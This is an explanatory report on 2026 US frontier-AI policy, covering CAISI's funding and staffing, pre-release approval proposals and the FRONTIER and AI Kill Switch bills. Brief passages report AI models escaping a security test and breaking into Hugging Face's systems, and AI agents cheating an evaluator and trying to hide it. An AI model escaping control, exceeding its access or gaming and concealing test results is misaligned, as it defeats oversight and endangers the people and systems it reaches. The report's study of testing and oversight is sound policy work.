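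Khan also doubts that CAISI could take on all its proposed jobs at once. Testing models, setting standards, certifying assessors and measuring recursive self-improvement all depend on immature science and the same few experts. New agencies often do badly when they start several unfamiliar jobs together. On the staffing estimates above, CAISI would have to grow tenfold if its budget rose from the 2026 appropriation to $100 million. It could not do that well in a single year, so a steady rise over several years would probably achieve more than a sudden increase. This also supports OpenAI's view that new duties should come gradually.

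### Pay and conflicts of interest

CAISI competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, the top of the government's ordinary pay scale in Washington in 2025. It says senior researchers and team leaders would have to earn more, under special pay rules for scientists and senior professionals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily make more money in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

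An employee with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic might have to give up far more than a salary to join CAISI. Rozen reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing when it published the blueprint, and that Anthropic had just filed for one.

OpenAI says that hiring rules like those for CHIPS would let CAISI offer competitive pay, but Khan thinks they would only speed up hiring. Faster hiring would still help, because good candidates may take other jobs during a months-long process. But CAISI will probably never match the companies on pay, so it has to offer things they can't, such as access to secret information, a chance to see several developers' unreleased models, and public service. Those attractions are stronger for a two-year posting than for a whole career, which is why both Kratsios and OpenAI favour tours of duty.

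Tours of duty risk creating conflicts of interest. Khan writes that a credible evaluator has to hire from frontier developers, because the expertise barely exists anywhere else, and that this makes a revolving door between CAISI and the industry almost unavoidable. OpenAI proposes tours of duty without mentioning any safeguards. Khan wants rules on recusal (staying out of cases that involve a personal interest), barriers around staff with conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods before people move between CAISI and the industry.

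An engineer who helped build Heron might join CAISI for two years and hope to go back afterwards. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, so the engineer would normally have to sell any shares in Heron's developer or stay away from its models. The law doesn't cover a vaguer hope of being rehired later. The engineer could be lenient without falsifying anything, by describing a serious flaw as moderate or by ending the search for flaws a day early.

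Recusal deals with this, but it excludes the people at CAISI who know Heron best. In an office of about 22 people, keeping three or four of them away from one developer's models could leave a team without its best hacker or its only biologist. A larger staff makes recusal much easier, which is one of the better arguments for a bigger budget.

Competitors have the opposite worry, that the engineer might test a rival company's unreleased model and return to Heron's developer with valuable techniques. A ban on sharing trade secrets would cover documents and code, but people can't forget what they have learned. A long cooling-off period would help, but it would also discourage the people whom tours of duty are meant to attract. A workable compromise might be to let former testers return to their old company but keep them off any product that competes with a model they examined.

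CAISI could also recruit more people with no ties to the developers. IFP mentions loans of staff from other agencies and temporary assignments from universities and other non-profits under a federal exchange law. It regards these as stopgaps that could not sustain even a limited CAISI.

Another of IFP's suggestions, the EPIC Act, could create a financial conflict of interest. The proposed law would set up a non-profit foundation through which industry and philanthropists could support NIST, including by funding fellowships for CAISI. IFP says that appropriations should still pay for CAISI's main work. But if Heron's developer paid for the fellowship of the person who tested Heron, outsiders would have good reason to distrust the result. The foundation could avoid this by pooling donations and giving donors no say over who receives the money.

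### What CAISI had received by December 2026

On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is double what CAISI received in 2026, but $8 million less than the administration requested for 2027.

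Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but later withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need, and that the right figure would be clearer when the bill was ready for the full House. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but did not want to risk the bill's progress. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

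If the limit on experts stayed in the bill, a later increase in funding could leave CAISI with money it could not spend on the people it needed most.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which gave Obernolte a new argument. At the hearing that week he told Kratsios that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that the office could "certainly benefit from more resources" but did not endorse a figure. By then Republicans, Democrats, the White House science adviser and OpenAI all supported a larger CAISI.

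None of this had produced a larger appropriation by early December. The House version of the 2027 spending bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, close to the administration's request, but Gates and Szakal do not give CAISI's share. The Senate version would give NIST as a whole $1.1 billion. The summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions artificial intelligence among NIST's fields but gives no figure for CAISI.

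Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a final spending law. A stopgap measure is funding the government until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such measures generally continue the previous year's funding, and CAISI's regular budget was unchanged six months after Altman's visit. In November, ABC News still put it at $10 million a year.

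The administration could have moved some money without waiting for Congress. IFP says that roughly 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible and that Commerce has a separate fund, typically tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-off investments. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to test models for them. These sources would suit a single purchase, such as a classified computer system, better than salaries, which CAISI has to pay every year.

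NIST expanded its own testing in July with a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A test is more trustworthy when developers have never seen its data, because a model can't have learned the answers in training. But grading general performance is different from testing whether Heron can break into a water plant.

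The biggest change was in who directed CAISI's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would mean the White House had a part in running it before Altman arrived in June.

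Former officials said in November that CAISI reported informally to the White House, which is consistent with the earlier account, though both accounts rely on unnamed sources. OpenAI had wanted CAISI to be closer to the top of the government, and in a sense it got this. But it had also wanted the arrangement to be set in law, with a director answering to the Secretary or someone of similar rank, and CAISI had no permanent director.

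Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others who follow the office think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money, ABC News reported. Both could happen, but the critics have stronger evidence so far, since CAISI had stopped publishing its research and its allocation had not grown. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

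The administration also renamed the office. On 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the office CAISSI, where the final "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Obernolte's bill would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

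## How a pre-release approval requirement would work

Two published plans come closest to the approval rule that Altman asked Congress to reject, though neither would clearly require an official's consent before every release. A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would bar a model's release until its developer cooperates with testing. A week after Altman's meetings in Washington, Anthropic proposed letting the government stop a model after an evaluation has found it dangerous.

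### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. The bill applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure that California, New York and Illinois also use. It has no revenue threshold, unlike the main duties in those states' laws, so a small company with a large model would have the same obligations as OpenAI.

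A developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the department requested, including the model's code, training data and weights. Until it complied, it could not sell the model, publish it or otherwise give outsiders access. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit. It would reach the highest fine in the three state laws within three days and total at least $365 million after a year.

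These duties begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so the department could demand the weights of a model that a company used only internally. OpenAI's proposed evaluation would not cover such a model.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imagined model that can attack water plants, hands over everything the department requests. The department runs classified tests in which skilled attackers try to get around Heron's safeguards. It then sends the developer a formal report on the danger to water plants, perhaps with recommended containment measures. The developer can still release Heron, because the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse approval.

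The bill blocks a release only when the developer fails to cooperate. PYMNTS, citing Axios, wrote that developers could not deploy their models until they met criteria set by the programme, but the bill contains no such criteria. If Heron's developer withheld the training data as a trade secret, it could not release the model and the daily fines would begin. The bill provides no appeal, so the developer would have to challenge the department under general administrative law.

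Delay is a more likely obstacle than refusal. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define "participate", so the department might argue that a developer hasn't finished participating until testing ends. A short-staffed programme could then hold Heron back indefinitely without deciding that it was dangerous. Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) points out that the bill also provides no new money, and calls it a de facto regulatory scheme that would "morph into an active regulatory effort".

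The text gives that prediction some support. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal were therefore proposing mandatory evaluation first, with a possible approval requirement to follow in a later law.

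### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have the power to refuse releases from the start. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that frontier models should be tested and audited, as aeroplanes are, and that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. He explained that the risks were still too vague for good rules in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He decided it was time for binding rules because of the exceptional hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

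Anthropic's detailed proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more tentative than the essay, because it lists the power to block releases under "possible approaches" and would let lawmakers start with lighter requirements. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would examine the models and the developer's unredacted risk report, then publish a review.

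A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards working.

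The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

Suppose Heron's developer releases it on 1 September. In October the evaluator gets past the safeguards and publishes the result. Under one version of Anthropic's plan, the agency has to sue, asking a court to restrict Heron to vetted security firms. Because attackers may already be using the model, a provisional restriction takes effect at once and ends after a set period unless the court upholds it. The developer can use a fast-track review to argue that the evaluator had access no real attacker would have, or that the agency has not restricted an equally capable rival model. If the developer loses, it has to fix the safeguards before Heron can return to general use.

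In this example the government acts a month after the release. Anthropic would require regular evaluations, but its framework doesn't require one before each release. The aviation comparison implies a stricter rule, since an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft while the regulator is still examining it. Congress would have to add a waiting period to get the same protection.

Anthropic also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would make political interference harder, but if government scientists found a danger in Heron that the evaluator had missed, the government could do little unless it could fault the evaluator's qualifications, independence, time or access. The outcome would depend heavily on a private evaluator, normally chosen by the developer. To discourage developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests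 that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

Another weakness of the fourth ground is that company lawyers would have a reason to choose milder words, because the agency could use a candid report of a "significant risk" against the developer.

### What a full approval rule would add

Researchers have described stricter systems that start before a model exists. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring government approval before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or gives customers access. They cite nuclear power as one example, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a gradual route, in which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and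 might eventually need approval for particular runs, as companies do for rocket launches.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives the most detailed plan, adapted from the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. Heron's developer would need permission to begin training, which would depend on its security measures and its forecasts of Heron's capabilities. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. The developer would then run the experiments and the regulator would verify them. If Heron met every requirement, the regulator would issue a card setting out the conditions for its release.

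A refusal under this plan would be based on a specific failed requirement, such as preventing a determined user from taking over a replica water plant. The developer would know the requirement months ahead and could contest that one test, which is easier than disputing a general judgment that Heron is unsafe.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's framework | Salvador's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
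| Who tests? | Energy Department | Developer and an independent evaluator | Developer, with the regulator checking |
| What if nobody acts? | Unclear, because the bill doesn't define participation | Developer can release the model | Model stays off the market |
| What can stop a release? | Failure to cooperate | One of four listed violations | Any unmet requirement |

The idea of licensing releases is older than all three. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that governments could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, in a passage quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*. They noted that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

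### What a tester must measure to justify a refusal

After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the country still had no clear answer on what evidence should trigger such a step. To justify refusing Heron, a tester would need to estimate what it can do without safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to bypass. The tester would also need to know how much Heron adds to what attackers can already do, and how much harm could follow. For example, keeping Heron off the market would protect almost nobody if a free model can attack water plants equally well.

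A simple rule shows how demanding this is. A refusal is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, *H* is the damage from that catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the delay to the developer and its customers. Suppose a 60-day delay costs $200 million. For a catastrophe costing $1 billion, the refusal has to lower the chance by more than 20 percentage points. For one costing $100 billion, 0.2 points is enough. Testers might be able to defend an estimate of one in five, but they have no test that can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.02%. Refusals meant to prevent the worst disasters would therefore depend heavily on judgment.

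Testers would also make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year, three of them too dangerous to release, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. On average it would stop 2.7 dangerous models and 2.7 safe ones, so half the refusals would be wrong. Retesting the models that failed, for example on appeal, would raise the share of correct refusals to 90% if the second test had the same error rates and the two tests made independent mistakes. But it would also allow the release of about 0.3 more dangerous models a year.

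Several researchers doubt that current tests can support such decisions. A 2026 position paper gives its conclusion in its title, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's safety scores do not indicate how it will perform after release, because large models often succeed at a benchmark without really solving the task behind it. The models can interfere with tests, too. In OpenAI's internal training and evaluations between May and July 2026, AI agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

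These doubts are a stronger reason to distrust a finding that a model is safe than a finding that it is dangerous. If testers watch Heron break into an accurate replica of a water plant, they know it can do this, whatever the faults of their benchmarks, but they learn much less if it fails. Current tests therefore suit a rule that blocks models shown to be dangerous better than one that releases only models "proven safe", the standard a White House adviser borrowed from drug regulation in May.

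Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, testers would collect data on threats to infrastructure and on the "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. No laboratory experiment could show what Heron will do to employment. Anthropic's four categories of danger are much closer to what testers can examine.

### The argument for a power to refuse

Supporters of approval argue that some harms cannot be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent or limit it beforehand. Published weights are the clearest case. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies, and proposes that regulators be able to pause a release after a test resembling a bank stress test.

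The claim is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. The type of harm also matters, since water companies can repair software flaws but a released virus can spread on its own. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. Irreversibility is a good reason to require approval before anyone publishes dangerous weights or releases Egret, the imagined model that can guide a novice through growing a virus. For Heron, the power to restrict access quickly might be enough.

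Supporters also claim that competing developers give these harms too little weight. Developers were saying something similar by September 2026, when Amodei had written that the industry had to slow its improvement of frontier models and Altman had agreed, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. But a company that slowed down alone could lose its position without making the world safer. Anthropic's computing agreements, worth up to $517 billion by one estimate, add to the pressure to release products that pay for them.

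Anthropic held Mythos back, which shows that a developer can resist this pressure. Just Security argues that the public should not have to depend on that restraint, because the next company might release a similar model widely. The argument is persuasive even if most developers behave responsibly, since one careless release could be enough to cause harm.

Approval also requires tests that can detect the danger in time. Tests can probably do this for some cyber abilities, but the evidence that they can do it for loss of control is much weaker. A law that gave the tester the same power over both risks would rely on more than testers can now deliver.

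The final claim, that only a power to refuse will change what developers do, is too strong. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within a day, without being ordered to. Anthropic itself describes a power to "block or deter". In its summary of the framework, it also calls for fines that rise with repeated violations and depend on global revenue.

However, a fine may not deter a developer if the release is valuable enough. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion faces a fine of 2%, or $400 million, and expects Heron to earn $1 billion before a competitor catches up. It would make more money by releasing Heron and paying the fine. A ban removes that option, but it works only if officials are prepared to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a power to stop "is a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

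### The main objections

The best-known drawback of requiring approval is delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1968, three years after it was available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates that delays in approving this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials get the blame when an approved drug kills someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for approval.

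The newsletter contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model is typically useful. This comparison overstates the likely delay, because the figure for drugs includes discovery and years of research. A 60-day review would take up 13% to 20% of a model's useful life, which is a substantial loss but far shorter than a ten-year wait. Starting tests during training, as in Salvador's plan, would shorten the wait after the model was ready.

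Keeping the rules up to date may be harder. Mark and Scher consider slow federal rulemaking the largest obstacle to approval. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would add to the problem, because the Energy Secretary could not change the definition of a covered model until Congress passed a joint resolution.

Approval could also push developers into changes that do little for safety. An official who worried about Heron might insist that it refuse every question about pumps and valves, which would make it useless to the engineers who repair water plants. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety rules, Amodei writes that under a rigid list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The law could limit this by having the regulator specify the danger to reduce, leave the method to the developer, and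 test the result.

Critics worry most about political influence. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions from it. Castro expects companies to compete on their standing with regulators as well as the quality of their models. Anthropic's court requirement and short list of violations would address much of this concern, though officials could still favour a friendly company by not suing it.

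A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers drug-style approval deeply flawed but concedes that a process set by Congress would at least offer published reasons, limits on officials' powers and a chance to appeal. The informal controls the White House used in June lacked all three. Mowshowitz goes further in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* and supports a well-designed approval system, provided it covers only the leading developers' biggest models and has formal procedures that are hard to abuse.

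An approval law would probably also face a free speech challenge. Out of Control compares approval for AI models to an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before anyone can hear it. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow approval rules with proper procedural safeguards, and doubt that the First Amendment protects model weights. Courts have not settled the question, and the main precedent Mark and Scher discuss, a 1990s dispute over encryption software, is not binding.

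Critics also say that an approval requirement would favour large companies. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory vetting would damage competition and add little security. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to an approval process designed by established drug companies that makers of generic drugs could not afford. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that restrict cheaper open models, but the plan's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most small developers.

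The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more open to this criticism. It covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a large enough model, which might include a university laboratory that adapts a published model. OpenAI could easily pay the minimum fine of $1 million a day for a week, but the same fine could bankrupt a startup.

Exempting small developers could leave out some dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general tests. A small biology model could therefore fall outside both plans. Congress could add a narrow rule for such models without requiring approval for every startup's chatbot.

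Foreign developers are the hardest problem. Castro argues that Americans could still download open models released abroad, so requiring approval would burden American companies without keeping the ability from criminals. The senators' bill applies to foreign commerce and open releases, but the Energy Department would struggle to enforce it against a developer with no American business. If foreign models took six months to reach Heron's level, refusing Heron would still give water companies that time to repair their systems, but it would achieve very little if an equivalent foreign model was already available.

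### How far the comparisons with medicines and aircraft hold

Approval regimes for medicines and aircraft grew out of disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell, as Salvador recounts. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to provide evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them. The law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Like OpenAI's proposed evaluation, early drug approval had a short deadline, but officials could refuse a drug within that time.

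AI is similar in that the company knows far more about its product than buyers do, and its mistakes can kill people who had no way to check it. Salvador adds that there are few frontier models and that developers build them in fairly standard stages, so a regulator could examine each one. But scientists still have to develop tests for many of the dangers from AI, whereas in 1937 a laboratory could already detect the poison and the company had no duty to test for it.

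The FDA's experience with AI suggests how a drug-style standard could affect AI models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's regime for AI medical devices highest for accountability among those it compares, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw permission to sell. Most of these devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices when the paper appeared in April 2026. If frontier models had to meet the same standard for every use, a regulator might be unable to approve any of them.

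Salvador counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. Certification can also fail, as it did when the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regime in which developers run most of the tests could fail in the same way.

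Aircraft software is also easier to certify than a frontier model. Engineers can check conventional code against exact requirements, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation has no comparable measuring instrument. Even aviation has trouble with machine learning. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), aviation standards call for developers to finish and document each phase before starting the next, but developers improve neural networks by repeatedly training and testing them. The FAA model that Amodei recommends therefore doesn't yet include a settled method for certifying AI.

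Frequent updates make the difference larger. Anthropic would require a new public report when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards. Developers and officials would often disagree about whether a change is material.

Customers can use Heron for almost anything people do on a computer, whereas a medicine has stated uses and an aircraft has one basic job. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that controls on developers can stop a dangerous ability before it spreads, but warns that they risk becoming "authority without consequence". A tester can judge what Heron can do and still know little about where people will use it. A sensible approval would therefore set separate conditions for different kinds of user.

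## The bills before Congress in 2026

On 4 June, the day after Altman's meetings, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that met both of his requests. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year and would not have let any agency veto a model's release. Congress did not pass it. By early December, the three main bills on frontier models all included provisions that would let the government block a dangerous model.

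### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an override of state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Four other House members, two from each party, joined them in publishing the 269-page text for comment.

The main duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo two audits a year. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. CAISI would set standards and oversee the auditors. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the draft relies entirely on private audits after a model is trained. The developer of Heron, the imagined model that can attack water plants, could therefore sell it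 for months before an auditor looked at it. OpenAI's blueprint was stricter on this point, since CAISI would eventually test such a model before release.

The draft would also stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The draft would affect more than safety laws, overriding a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

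Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### The July incident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, House members proposed two bills, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act responded directly to the danger of a model escaping its developer's control. Obernolte and Trahan had already been preparing the other bill, the FRONTIER Act, for seven weeks, so the incident mainly gave them a new argument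 for it. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the incident "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Reuters did not name the second bill but described it as a bipartisan proposal for security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The bill's date, six sponsors and new Commerce post match those of the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, the FRONTIER Act reworks the Commerce provisions of the Great American AI Act after comments from outside groups.

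The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets three levels of duty:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on it by the day of release and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in the past three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly outside audit.
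- Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion in that time must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by Commerce.

The bill's thresholds depend partly on spending, so it would cover some companies that the June draft did not. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $100 million a year would have to publish a framework and pay for audits.

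The assessor's job is harder than the auditor's. It must decide whether Egret, the imagined model that can guide a novice through growing a virus, has safeguards good enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must report at least every six months and cover models the developer uses only internally. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the assessor has another seven days to give an opinion on that response.

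Assessors have some reason to be strict. Commerce must revoke an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the developer chooses and pays its assessor, and the bill shields assessors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk also requires estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

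The bill addresses some of Fatima Faisal Khan's criticisms of OpenAI's blueprint. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would rule on disputed redactions in the assessors' reports. Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, and loss of control over a model even during internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers help with a cyber weapon, so it would cover an attack in which a person used Heron to break into a water plant.

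The bill does less to meet Altman's second request. It doesn't mention CAISI and provides no money for government testing. Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI would have to provide for both the office and its budget.

### How Commerce could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would not require approval before a release, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training, internal use or release, and could apply only to certain users.

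Suppose Heron's developer releases it on 1 September, and four days later its assessor finds that Heron poses such a risk. The assessor must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The case could then go as follows:

- On 10 September, the Secretary issues a provisional order limiting Heron to vetted security firms. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
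- By 20 September, the developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
- By 20 October, the Secretary must decide the outcome if the developer applied on the last possible day.
- On 25 October, the provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, D.C., but before the order is final it can bring only constitutional claims. Ignoring an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to prison.

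The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge damage. A Secretary could argue that Heron poses the risk today even if an attack might be a year away. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement, so a member of the president's Cabinet makes the final decision.

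The same section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and under this bill a developer could sue to stop a similar move. If officials gave a different reason, such as keeping the model from a foreign rival, the developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real reason.

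This arrangement differs from both options Altman discussed. A developer could release Heron without permission, as he wanted, but the government could withdraw it or stop a planned release, which OpenAI's blueprint would not allow CAISI to do.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but only where they concern catastrophic risk. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption" and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. State whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside those three areas.

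The bill's override has no end date, unlike the three-year version in June. The federal duties would also start later than the override. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the first federal safety frameworks would be due a year later, and the duty to hire an assessor would begin a year after Commerce had licensed one that could take on a client. The bill would therefore create the same gap that Khan feared in OpenAI's plan.

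Even the override's reach is uncertain. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that its existing law imposes nothing new. The sponsors evidently disagree, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A court would probably have to decide.

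### The AI Kill Switch Act and Warner's proposal

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that put lives or the economy at risk. The department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

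Reuters mentions no required tests in its account of the bill, and no effect on state law. Without tests, officials may not know what a model can do until it does it, so a shutdown power would help mainly after something has gone wrong. It would be more useful in an incident like the one in July than for a planned release of Heron, where the danger is what customers might ask the model to do.

Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed requiring companies to submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release. As Reuters describes it, this is close to OpenAI's mandatory evaluation, but the testing would go to the intelligence agency Trump had chosen, not to a civilian office.

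### The Senate talks

In September, Senators Ted Cruz of Texas, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. The talks were mainly a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people familiar with the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a law before the November elections, and that the senators might introduce it within days.

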